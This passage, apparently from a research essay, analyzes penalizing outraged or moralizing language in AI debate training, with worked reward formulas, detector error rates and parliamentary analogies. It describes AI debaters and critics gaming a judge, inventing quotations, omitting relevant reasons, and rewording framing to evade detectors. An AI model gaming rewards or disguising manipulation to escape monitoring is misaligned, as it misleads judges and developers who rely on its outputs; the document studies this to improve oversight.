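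A further objection is that outrage can be justified. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger is apt when it responds to a real wrong and is in proportion to it, even if expressing it makes matters worse. She is replying to critics of political anger, who often argue that even people with a real grievance should stay calm because anger backfires. She also thinks that anger can be a way of appreciating an injustice, which is more than knowing that it happened. Telling victims to calm down forces them to choose between an apt response and their own interests, which she considers a further injustice.

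A debate penalty would impose a similar choice on anyone who speaks for a wronged person. Detectors in this field score a speech's language without checking whether the wrong took place, so they would penalize apt and inapt anger equally.

The strongest reply is that a speaker can state the reason without the anger. A speaker who says "The hospital promised to continue her treatment, and she turned down a place elsewhere because of that promise" tells the board what the wrong would be and why it is serious. An opponent can check both claims. If an AI debater has no feelings, it loses nothing by staying calm. Its outrage is also a poor guide to how bad the wrong is, because a debater trained to win will express outrage whenever that wins votes.

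This reply is a convincing defense of penalizing contempt and demands for punishment, but less so of existing detectors, because many of them would also penalize the calm sentence.

### What an unequal score costs

Suppose that honest speeches for continuing the treatment have an average detector score of 0.3, and honest speeches for the vaccinations average 0.1. With a penalty weight λ of 0.2, the treatment side loses 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of reward and the vaccination side loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The handicap is the difference:

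λ × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, this equals four percentage points of judge votes. The treatment side would have to win 54% of the votes to earn as much as the vaccination side does with 50%. The rhetorical tactics in Liu and colleagues' detective debates shifted votes by 8.6 points, so the penalty could introduce a bias about half as large as the one it was meant to remove.

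The effect on training depends on who picks the sides. A debater that chooses its own answer would argue for the vaccinations unless the treatment was at least four points more likely to win. It could therefore avoid the honest answer only because defending that answer drew a larger penalty.

Assigning the sides prevents this, but the treatment debater can still avoid some of the penalty by leaving out the promise to the patient. If doing so lowers its score from 0.3 to 0.1, it gains 0.04 in reward, so it will omit the promise whenever mentioning it would raise its chance of winning by less than four percentage points. The judge would then not hear a relevant reason, and a developer who read the transcript would see a calm debate with no sign of the omission.

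### A test with matched speeches

A developer can measure the handicap before training. The test needs pairs of honest speeches that are as similar as possible except in one respect.

| What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The side the speech supports | The question, length, number of reasons and calmness |
| Whether the reasons concern duties or consequences | The side, length and calmness |
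| The language | The claims and the strength of feeling |
| The dialect | The claims and the strength of feeling |
| The group a sentence mentions, such as a religion | Every other word |

The side and the kind of reason often go together, so a test has to vary them separately to show which one the detector is reacting to. The vaccinations also have a duty-based defense, for instance that the hospital owes every child in the county basic protection. If a speech making that argument scores as high as the one about the promise, the detector is reacting to talk of duties and not to the side.

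Native speakers should write or at least revise the speeches in each language, since translation can change the tone. For dialects, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, recommends labels from people over automatic guesses, warning that identifying a dialect from text alone is difficult and contested. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates the dialect of tweets automatically, with a program trained on 60 million tweets and their locations. Mire and colleagues used both machine-translated and human-written dialect texts, which would help a developer see whether the translation itself had caused a difference.

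Before any scoring, people with different political views should read the speeches without knowing the purpose of the test. They should check that the two speeches in each pair are equally honest, strong and calm, and the developer should replace any pair that fails. Otherwise, one speech might score higher simply because it was angrier.

The developer then runs the detector on every speech, subtracts one score from the other in each pair, and averages the differences. Multiplying the average by λ gives the handicap in reward. Assuming the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, 100 pairs would give a 95% interval of about ±0.03 around the average. With λ = 0.2, that is ±0.006 of reward, or 0.6 points of judge votes, which is precise enough to detect a four-point handicap easily. The developer needs about 100 pairs for each comparison, because pairs in standard English can't be used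 to estimate the handicap for Hindi or dialect.

The test should also include an outraged version of each speech. A detector could give calm speeches on both sides the same score but catch 80% of the outraged speeches on one side and only 50% on the other. Debaters on the second side would escape penalties for outrage more often, and a test with only calm speeches would miss this.

The right fix for a large handicap depends on its cause. If the detector misreads a dialect or a language, better labels or adversarial training may fix it. If honest speeches on one side need more moral words, a more accurate detector of moral words won't help, and the developer needs one that targets contempt or refusal to compare. Lowering the penalty weight, λ, reduces the handicap in either case. Keeping the handicap in the hospital example below one point of judge votes would require a λ below 0.05. But a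 fully outraged speech, with a score of 1, would then lose less than five points, and training would still reward outrage that gained more votes than the penalty took away.

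## Putting the penalty into the debate reward

To train debaters, a developer has to turn the verdict into a number. One way is to ask the judge for several votes on the same debate and let J be the share of votes that a debater receives. The simplest penalty then subtracts a multiple of that debater's detector score:

R = J − λD

Suppose the outraged speech in the hospital debate wins six of eight votes and scores 0.8 on the detector, while the opposing speech scores 0.2. With λ = 0.2, the outraged debater's reward is 0.75 − 0.16 = 0.59 and its opponent's is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

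The outraged debater still earns more than its opponent, but that comparison matters little for training. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, has a debater write several speeches in the same situation and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. So the penalty works if a calmer speech by the same debater would have earned more than 0.59.

### Three forms of the penalty

| Form | Reward of debater A | Main weakness |
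|---|---|---|
| Simple | J_A − λD_A | The two rewards no longer have a constant sum |
| Relative | J_A − λ(D_A − D_B) | A can profit by provoking B |
| Threshold | J_A − λ × max(0, D_A − τ) | Outrage below the level τ costs nothing |

Without a penalty, the two rewards always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only if the other loses. Under the simple form, they add up to 1 − λ(D_A + D_B), which is 0.80 in the example, and both debaters can gain by avoiding language that the detector flags. It would be good if both avoided insults, but they would also both reduce their penalties by never discussing the promise to the patient.

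Strict opposition is not always best for learning, though. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study mathematically how debaters learn from a judge's verdicts. They construct a case in which opposing debaters can get half of all rounds wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. A developer therefore shouldn't give up much to keep the sum of the debaters' rewards constant.

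The relative form keeps the sum of the two rewards constant, because whatever one debater loses through the penalty, the other gains. In the example, the rewards become 0.63 and 0.37. The added term, λD_B, changes A's behavior only if A can influence B's score. A can't do this if both debaters write at the same time or if A speaks last, so in those cases the simple and relative forms give A the same incentives.

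If debater A speaks first, it can try to provoke B into an angry reply. The question "Which of these children would my opponent let die?" might score lower on the detector than the reply it draws. If the question raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.3, then with λ = 0.2 A gains 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04, the same as it would gain from four percentage points of judge votes. If the detector is a word list, A doesn't need to provoke an angry reply, because B's score also rises when B quotes an insult to answer it.

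The threshold form penalizes honest moral argument less. In the earlier example, honest speeches averaged 0.3 for the treatment and 0.1 for the vaccinations. Setting τ at 0.3 would remove most of the resulting handicap, although treatment speeches scoring above 0.3 would still be penalized. But the vaccination side could then add 0.2 of indignation without penalty, while any the treatment side added would lower its reward.

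A stricter version would apply a fixed penalty to every speech above the threshold. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) describes a similar method for agents in text-based games, where a language model scored how immoral each possible action was and the researchers converted the score to a yes-or-no answer at a fixed cutoff to reduce noise. In a debate, a speech just above the cutoff would then receive the same penalty as a tirade. Penalizing only the excess means that a small scoring error changes the penalty only slightly.

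### How large the penalty has to be

Let g be the extra share of votes that outrage wins, and ΔD the amount by which it raises the detector score. By switching from a plain speech to an outraged one, a debater gains g and loses λΔD. The plain speech therefore earns more if

λ > g / ΔD

Suppose outrage raises a debater's vote share from 0.50 to 0.58 and detector score from 0.2 to 0.8. For the penalty to outweigh the gain in votes, λ must exceed 0.08 / 0.6, or about 0.133.

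The gain of 0.08 is an assumption, chosen to be close to the 8.6 points that rhetorical tactics gained in the detective debates. Across the 95% interval for the 8.6-point estimate, the minimum λ would range from about 0.05 to 0.24.

The condition also compares only two speeches, but a debater can choose one in between. Suppose a mildly indignant speech wins 0.55 of the votes and scores 0.4. The table shows what each speech would earn.

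| λ | Plain speech | Mildly indignant speech | Outraged speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.58** |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | **0.51** | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | **0.47** | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | **0.44** | 0.43 | 0.34 |

At a λ of 0.20, outrage no longer raises the debater's reward, but the debater still does best by toning it down to mild indignation rather than dropping it. Mild indignation gains 0.05 in votes and raises the score by only 0.2, so λ has to exceed 0.25 to deter it. At that level, the simple form would handicap the honest treatment side in the earlier example by five percentage points. The developer has to decide whether mild indignation does more damage than that handicap.

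The other two forms need a larger λ. With a threshold of 0.3, the penalty applies to only 0.5 of the outraged speech's score, so the minimum λ needed to deter it rises from 0.133 to 0.16. For mild indignation, the penalty applies to only 0.1 of the score, and deterring it would take a λ above 0.5.

Under the relative form, the minimum depends on how the opponent reacts. If outrage raises the opponent's score by x, the condition becomes

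λ > 0.08 / (0.6 − x)

For x = 0.3, the minimum penalty weight doubles to about 0.27. If the opponent replies with equal outrage, x is 0.6 and the two penalties cancel out, so no weight is large enough. This is a serious weakness in any debate where speakers take turns, so the simple form is the safer starting point.

### What detector errors do to learning

All of this assumes that the detector reliably gives outraged speeches higher scores. Suppose instead that it gives each speech a score of either 0 or 1, and that it flags a share t of outraged speeches and a share f of plain ones. An outraged speech then loses λt on average and a plain one loses λf, so the condition becomes

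λ > g / (t − f)

| Outraged speeches flagged (t) | Plain speeches flagged (f) | Minimum λ if outrage gains 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | No λ is large enough |

The second row uses the error rates assumed earlier for a detector about as good as the Digital Outrage Classifier. If a detector flagged plain speeches more often than outraged ones, the penalty would encourage outrage.

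Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the same kind of difference governs learning when a faulty checker marks answers right or wrong. They analyzed a training method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If p is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

−η × (a − b) / σ × p²(1 − p)²

where a is the share of good answers that the checker accepts, b is the share of bad answers it accepts, η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. When a − b is positive, bad answers die out. When it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

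According to their analysis, errors slow learning but don't change its end result as long as a − b is positive. This doesn't carry over to a debate penalty, because the judge's votes reward the outrage that the penalty discourages. For training to discourage outrage, t − f must exceed g / λ, which is 0.4 with a gain of 0.08 and a λ of 0.2. A detector that flagged 65% of outraged speeches and 35% of plain ones would be clearly better than chance, but its t − f would be only 0.3, so training would still favor outrage.

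The formula also suggests that outrage would disappear slowly once it became rare, because training can discourage outrage only when the debater produces it. The factor p²(1 − p)² is about 640 times smaller when 1% of speeches are outraged than when half are.

Random error in the scores would do little harm by comparison. In an evenly matched debate with eight independent votes, chance alone gives J a standard deviation of about 0.18. If D had a random error of 0.15, a λ of 0.2 would reduce it to 0.03 in the reward, which would barely increase the total error. But most detectors give the same text the same score every time, so their errors are tied to particular wordings, and a debater can learn to exploit them.

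Errors in the verdict may do more damage than errors in the penalty. Lechner and colleagues compare debate with ordinary online learning, in which a learner makes a prediction and then sees the correct answer. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes roughly k extra mistakes. Debaters see only the verdict on their own debate. For some problems where debaters would make d mistakes under a perfect judge, Lechner and colleagues prove that k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

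This applies to a noisy penalty only by analogy. In these proofs, wrong verdicts can fall in the worst possible places and the debaters cooperate, whereas a completely mistaken detector score shifts the reward by at most λ. Still, debaters who learn only from rewards have no other way to discover that a reward was wrong.

Experiments also suggest that small differences in a detector's accuracy can matter a great deal. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that, under one training method, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply as the detector caught fewer lies.

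Even with a correct formula, training may not produce the behavior that the formula favors. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a version of debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each of them is to be true. The rewards favored honesty in theory, but in practice they were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. The first model barely changed during training, and the second showed no steady improvement. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so stronger models might have learned more.

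### The nearest precedent is a penalty on length

No published experiment appears to have added a penalty for moral or outraged language to debate training, though researchers have tried most of the parts separately. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) used classifiers that score text from 0 to 1 on moral values such as care and fairness, but it used the scores to reward a model for following those values, and it did not involve debate. *ToMAP* (2025) describes training a model to persuade others, with penalties for repeating itself and for exceeding 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

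The closest precedent is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of the model, the solver, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, argued that it was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training.

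In preliminary runs, the critic's speeches became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They stated the limit in the prompt and subtracted an amount proportional to the number of words above it. This is the threshold form, with word count in place of the detector score:

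R = J − λ × max(0, words − limit)

They don't describe a matching bonus for the other debater, so the rewards would not have added up to 1 when a debater went over the limit, but training still worked.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic under a word limit | 74.7% |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% |

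Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Stable accuracy would be especially valuable to a developer working on the hospital question, who would have no answer key to show when to stop training.

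The 150-word limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, and Kenton and colleagues want to find less restrictive ways of balancing the debate.

At 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. A post about the same experiments describes critics that wrote in capital letters and insisted the solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

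When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic also invented quotations, and the judge easily accepted the critic's claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, but in those replies the solver turned to capital letters and accusations against the critic. The relative form would reward this kind of escalation.

These observations are the best evidence so far that debate training can produce heated language, and they come from mathematics, a subject that gives little reason for indignation. They don't show how many votes the heated language itself won, because it appeared alongside bluffing and invented evidence.

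Instructions alone may not prevent outrage language. The critic's usual prompt told it to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely conceded anything. A critic explicitly told to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way. Instructions to stay calm might also lose their effect on debaters if outrage won votes.

A developer could use a different λ for each role, because outrage from the solver and outrage from the critic do different harm. The DeepMind team plans to keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate, so it mostly doesn't mind how the critic behaves, provided the solver learns the right things. Outrage in a first answer would reach users directly, whereas outrage in a critique does harm only by misleading the judge.

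### Counting words and measuring outrage

Unlike a word limit, which a program can check exactly, an outrage penalty relies on an estimate. That estimate can be wrong, and it may be wrong more often for one side. A debater can also lower an outrage score by rewording the same insult, whereas the only way to lower a word count is to write less.

Kenton and colleagues could measure length exactly, but their word limit still had the side effect on explanation because length was only a stand-in for what they wanted to prevent. A padded critique and a thorough one can have the same word count. Penalizing contempt with a perfect detector might have a smaller side effect than a word limit, since contempt gives the judge little to check, but existing detectors are far from perfect.

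Even a penalty on length can fail. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a small model trained to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged them in pairs. The researchers penalized each argument for its length relative to the other seven, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. They think this happened because the penalty compared arguments only within a group, so it had no effect on growth that all eight shared.

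An outrage penalty could have the same blind spot if the training method compares each speech with others from the same situation. If all of a debater's speeches become angrier together, none stands out. The developer should therefore track the average detector score throughout training and have people read samples in case the detector is missing something.

When the model argued about moral dilemmas in the same experiment, the AI judge rewarded words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other language feature that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured. These words became much more common between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas, while "because" and "though" became rarer.

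The model's moral judgment did not improve. It changed its verdict less often when the researchers reversed the order of the options (6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%), but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It was also about as likely as before to side with whichever party to a conflict was telling the story.

The votes themselves may therefore push debaters toward moralizing language, and a penalty would have to counteract that. The comparison with debate is imperfect because these arguments had no opponent and the model judged its own arguments. The researchers also measured words of obligation rather than outrage. "May" and "might" became more common too, so the model was growing more decisive but not necessarily more dogmatic.

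### Other experiments on training debaters

Other results on debate training are mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge produced no comparable gain. Kenton and colleagues describe a second 2026 experiment, on mathematics, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with baseless objections. They suspect the problems were too easy for the model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* concludes from this research that the problem of stopping debaters from exploiting the judge is still unsolved.

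One way around the problem is to stop basing the reward on a judge's decision. In *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to learn from other models' reasoning in a debate and reward it for answers that a program can check. Outrage doesn't affect that check, but this kind of reward can't be used for the hospital question because no program can check the answer.

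Another option is to leave the critic untrained, so it never learns which tone wins. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with a substitute for training that uses less compute. For each of 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each debater picked its most successful attempt out of several.

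On the programming questions, picking the solution that the judge liked best made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic fixed this. Also letting the critic pick its most damaging critique made almost no difference. If this held for real training, a developer could use an untrained critic and penalize only the solver. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Their result deserves more weight because they used reinforcement learning, although neither group tested a question about values.

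## The same framing in neutral-sounding words

A debater that loses reward for outrage might start comparing the options. Or it might use calmer words but keep treating the other option as unthinkable, which would lower its detector score and leave the judge no better informed.

### How the framing works without angry words

In unthinkability framing, a speaker declares a value exempt from comparison, then treats anyone who weighs it against other values as unfit to be heard. People don't want to be disqualified, so they stop making the comparison. This debating tactic uses the reaction to taboo tradeoffs that Tetlock and colleagues described.

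The outraged speech in the hospital debate goes through all three steps. So does this one, which an administrator could read aloud in a flat voice:

> Treatment for an enrolled patient is not part of the discretionary budget. A responsible board would not review options that exchange it for other programs. A member who asks for the comparison has misunderstood the board's role, and the chair should bear that in mind when assigning patient oversight. The board can move to the next item.

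| Step | Outraged speech | Administrative speech |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt a value from comparison | Even discussing "the price of a girl's life" is disgraceful | The treatment is outside the budget and the range of options |
| Disqualify anyone who weighs it | They have no conscience and nobody should trust them with a patient | They have misunderstood their role and may be unfit to oversee patients |
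| Stop the comparison | Anyone who wants to weigh this up should be ashamed | The board can move to the next item |

Like the outraged speech, the administrative one doesn't address the question of the vaccinations, but it contains no emotional words. "Responsible" is the closest to a moral word, and "properly advised" would have the same effect.

People often express moral commitments without moral vocabulary. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) gives the example of a sports fan who vows to support a team forever, whether the score is 10–0 or 0–10. The fan never mentions loyalty but won't weigh it against the team's results.

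A neutrally worded refusal to compare can also be legitimate. If the law forbids the hospital from ending a treatment it has begun, a speaker who says so helps the board. The wording might be almost identical to the administrative speech, but an opponent could check the claim by looking up the law.

### What the detectors could miss

| Detector | What it responds to | What it could miss in the administrative speech |
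|---|---|---|
| List of outrage words | Words such as "disgrace" | The whole framing, because no word matches |
| Outrage classifier | Signs of a perceived wrong, anger and blame | The blame, because no anger accompanies it |
| Moralization prompt | A moral value that supports a demand | The value, which the speaker never names, and the implied demand to keep paying |

A broad moral dictionary might match "responsible", but it would match the same word in an honest speech too.

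A low score from the outrage classifier would be correct, because Brady and colleagues' definition of outrage requires an emotion such as anger, and the administrative speech shows none on its surface. A more accurate classifier would therefore be no more likely to flag the speech.

The moralization prompt has a better chance of detecting this framing in neutral-sounding words because it doesn't depend on emotion. But 47% of the demands Becker and colleagues recorded were implicit, and models often missed those. The passages in the study all contained moral words, so the results can't show how well models detect moralization without them.

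A developer could instead ask a language model whether a speech treats an option as one that nobody may consider. A good model would probably flag the administrative speech, but it might also flag the speaker who correctly reports that the law forbids ending the treatment. Telling the two apart requires judging whether the exclusion is justified, which may be what the debaters are arguing about.

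### The reward for rewording

The table below adds a reworded speech to the earlier comparison of plain and outraged speeches. It keeps the framing of the outraged speech but uses administrative language. All the votes and detector scores are assumed, and the reward is again the vote share minus λ times the detector score.

| Speech | Share of votes | Detector score | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 1.2 |
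|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.46 | **0.26** |
| Outraged | 0.58 | 0.80 | **0.58** | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| Reworded | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.56 | **0.51** | **0.26** |

At λ = 0.2, outrage no longer improves a debater's score, but the reworded speech scores higher than the plain one. The judge is hardly better off, because the framing still gains 6 percentage points of votes instead of 8.

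Rewording overtakes outrage once λ exceeds 0.02 / 0.55, or about 0.04. The plain speech overtakes rewording only if

λ > (0.56 − 0.50) / (0.25 − 0.20) = 1.2

At that weight, the penalty can outweigh the verdict. A debater that won every vote with a detector score of 0.9 would receive a lower reward than one that lost every vote with a score of 0. The honest treatment side's handicap in the earlier example would grow from four percentage points to 24. The threshold form would not help either, because with a threshold of 0.3 the reworded speech would receive no penalty at any λ.

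The result depends heavily on the two figures assumed for the reworded speech. In the next table, the plain speech still has 0.50 of the votes and a score of 0.20.

| Votes for the reworded speech | Its detector score | λ above which the plain speech earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.56 | 0.20 | No λ is large enough |

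A moderate penalty could therefore work if calm framing wins very few votes or if the detector recognizes it fairly well.

### Veiled hostility and coded language

No published test seems to measure how well detectors recognize unthinkability framing in neutral words. The closest research is on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility toward a group without slurs or open threats. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) says that platforms' filters often miss it because writers use sarcasm and metaphor instead of profanity. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also describes it as far harder to detect than explicit hate.

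*SoftHateBench* (2026) comes closest to the debater's rewrite because it keeps the hostile position and changes how the text expresses it. Its 4,745 passages, which cover 28 target groups, look like reasonable discussion but use framing and appeals to values to steer readers toward blaming or excluding a group. Specialized classifiers, general language models and models built for safety screening all did worse on these passages than on explicit versions.

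This supports the assumption that rewording lowers the detector score, but it doesn't show whether a debate speech's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.25 or only to 0.50. The passages also attack groups of people, whereas a debater wants the judge to dismiss an option.

Making the detector more sensitive also makes it flag more harmless language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold at which a detector caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, often because they contained swearing or aggressive language. If a debate detector made similar errors, a blunt but honest debater would lose more reward than a polite one who shut down the comparison.

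Coded language can also hide a meaning. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested language models on Chinese online reviews in which customers disguised what they meant, as in the phrase in the title. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score. Newer models would probably do better.

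Coded phrases are less of a worry in debate because a phrase the judge doesn't understand should win no votes. They are slightly more of a concern with an AI judge, which might react to phrases a human reader would ignore.

Context can help a detector. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a system that consults AI agents for background on the communities concerned. It detected implicit hate better than three other prompting methods. Its remaining errors involved stereotypes that take wider social and political knowledge to understand. To judge the administrative speech, a detector would need to know what the board's rules allow.

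Developers can also update a detector as they find new phrases. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* notes that simple classifiers can handle veiled expressions once these are public knowledge. A developer who noticed "outside the range of options" in many transcripts could add labelled examples of it. But if the framing still won votes, training would reward the next phrase the detector didn't recognize.

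Labelling tone and content separately would at least make this visible. *Beyond Hate* (2026) labels memes this way. One label covers incivility, such as a rude or dismissive tone, and the other covers intolerance, which includes using stereotypes to disqualify people. A developer with similar labels for debate could see whether rudeness had fallen while disqualification stayed the same.

### Rewording after a warning

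People sometimes respond to a detector by changing only the wording of a message. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, researchers at Twitter reported a six-week experiment from 2021 with 219,052 users who were about to post a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. Half saw a prompt asking them to review the reply first, and they could then edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.

Users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals. Thirty-seven were less offensive, usually because the user had removed profanity or an attack, and three were more offensive. The other 60 were as offensive as before, including 23 with no real change and 18 in which the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

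Users who saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who didn't, according to *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). But the researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, so an insult that a user reworded well enough to pass would have counted as an improvement. When annotators read a separate sample of 1,113 revised replies, they judged only 34% to be inoffensive.

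The prompts also led some users to give up on the message, and those who had seen a prompt were less likely to write offensive replies later. The researchers had designed the prompt for people who write in the heat of the moment and might regret it. An AI debater that uses outrage because it wins votes isn't acting on impulse, so it may be less likely to reconsider and more likely to disguise the same framing in neutral-sounding words.

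But Twitter's users had little reason to disguise anything, because they could send the original wording without a penalty. A debater would lose reward every time it used language the detector flagged.

### Euphemism under parliamentary bans

Parliaments offer a closer parallel because their members want to win arguments and a presiding officer can punish them for their language. In parliaments that follow the British model, members may not call each other liars. They use "considerable ingenuity" to get around such rules, according to *Unparliamentary Language*, a page on TheyWorkForYou, a website about the British Parliament. NZHistory's *Unparliamentary words* says some New Zealand members found expressions that conveyed their meaning without attracting the Speaker's attention.

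In *Are You Calling Me a Liar?*, Nathan Cooper, writing as Speaker of Alberta's legislature, reports that members have said a colleague "is not encumbered with the truth" and have mentioned the premier's "casual relationship with the truth". In 2021, a member accused the premier of making things up "out of whole cloth". Cooper recalls looking up the idiom, finding that it meant inventing something entirely, and telling the member to withdraw the remark because "you certainly can't do indirectly what you can't do directly".

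Such accusations continue despite the ban. Of Alberta's 508 rulings from the chair since 2019, about 9.5% concerned unparliamentary language, and 72% of those, or roughly 35 rulings, involved lying or related words.

A recent Australian ban on the word "lie" was no more successful at first. On May 14, 2026, the Speaker asked members not to use it or related words, but the House of Representatives' *Procedural Digest No. 10* (2026) lists "You're going to keep lying" among the offensive expressions from later that day. Two weeks later, The Spectator Australia's *Aussie Life* (2026) suggested reviving "terminological inexactitude", a phrase often credited to Winston Churchill as a substitute for "lie", although the column questions that story.

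Debaters can quickly learn which words a rule allows, as happened in New Zealand's parliament in August 2025. The Speaker allowed a minister to say that his opponents had repeated a "lie", reasoning that this did not accuse any particular person. Within minutes, the leader of the opposition used the word too. The next day, one of his colleagues spoke of "repeated lies", and another instead used "selective memory", "political amnesia" and "hypocrisy". The Speaker allowed all of these, although earlier rulings had banned euphemisms for lying. RNZ's *Lies, damn lies and parliamentary debate* (2025) compares the speeches to athletes testing a referee.

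These politicians had two days and a few speeches to explore the new rule, whereas an AI debater would have thousands of attempts during training. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade detection instead of avoiding the behavior the detector was built to find.

Alberta stopped using a list of banned expressions in 2012, and its Speakers now consider the context, including a member's tone and intent. This resembles replacing a word list with a reader who understands what the words mean. Such a reader can catch "out of whole cloth", but may be less consistent. *‘It’s a bit unfair on the bin chickens, don’t you think?’* (Bateman and Tynan, 2023) describes an Australian member who had to withdraw "WTF" five days after another member had used it without objection.

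Referees can also focus on the wrong thing. Bateman and Tynan, who work for the Australian House of Representatives, note that the word "liar" can break the rules while discriminatory or inflammatory language does not. Cooper describes how the Speaker in Manitoba ejected a member for refusing to withdraw her claim that the government didn't "give a crap" about Indigenous women and girls. The member objected that the legislature was more concerned about a word than about the crisis she had raised.

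These examples show that people can find substitutes for banned words, but not how often they do. Witty euphemisms end up in articles, but nobody records the members who dropped an accusation because of the ban. Also, unlike unthinkability framing, an accusation of lying may be a claim that listeners need to hear. In an AI debate, a debater has to be able to tell the judge that its opponent has said something false.

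### Whether calm framing would still mislead a judge

The reworded speech may win fewer votes than the 0.56 assumed above. Unthinkability framing works partly because people fear looking heartless, and a remark about discretionary budgets may not provoke that fear. Chen and Eger's results suggest that removing emotion could lose votes in debates about politics but gain them in debates about health and finance, and the hospital debate involves all three.

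Evidence from elections suggests that refusing to compare can help a speaker. In *The Absolutist Advantage*, Marietta (2009) analyzed US presidential debates from 1976 to 2004 and argued that Republicans relied more on sacred rhetoric, which appeals to indisputable beliefs instead of reasoned consequences, and that this often gave them an advantage. Sacred rhetoric, so defined, doesn't require an angry tone, but real debates don't come in matched calm and angry versions, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain in neutral words.

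Calm framing is also easier to answer. The opponent of the administrative speech could say:

> The treatment is on page two of the discretionary budget. The board reviewed it last year, and nothing in its rules prevents another review.

The judge can check both sentences. The outraged speech is harder to answer because the opponent has to explain why someone with a conscience would make the comparison at all. A penalty that pushed debaters from insults toward claims would improve the debate even if they kept trying to rule options out.

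This benefit may not last, because training would favor vaguer wording if opponents regularly disproved the claim about the budget. For example, no document can refute the claim that "a responsible board" would not review an option, because the speaker decides which boards count as responsible.

Open outrage also helps the judge in one way, because it is easy to notice. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, about one in four people identified the side using a tactic, and they were 15 percentage points less likely than the others to choose that side. If recognizing a tactic protects people, and calmer wording halved the number who recognized it, the side using the tactic would gain nearly two percentage points. This effect is small, but it could cancel much of the benefit of removing the angry words.

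The developer would also lose a warning. Readers who see outrage in a transcript can tell at once that something has gone wrong, but a developer who sees a calm transcript and a low detector score might conclude that the penalty had worked.

### An experiment to decide the question

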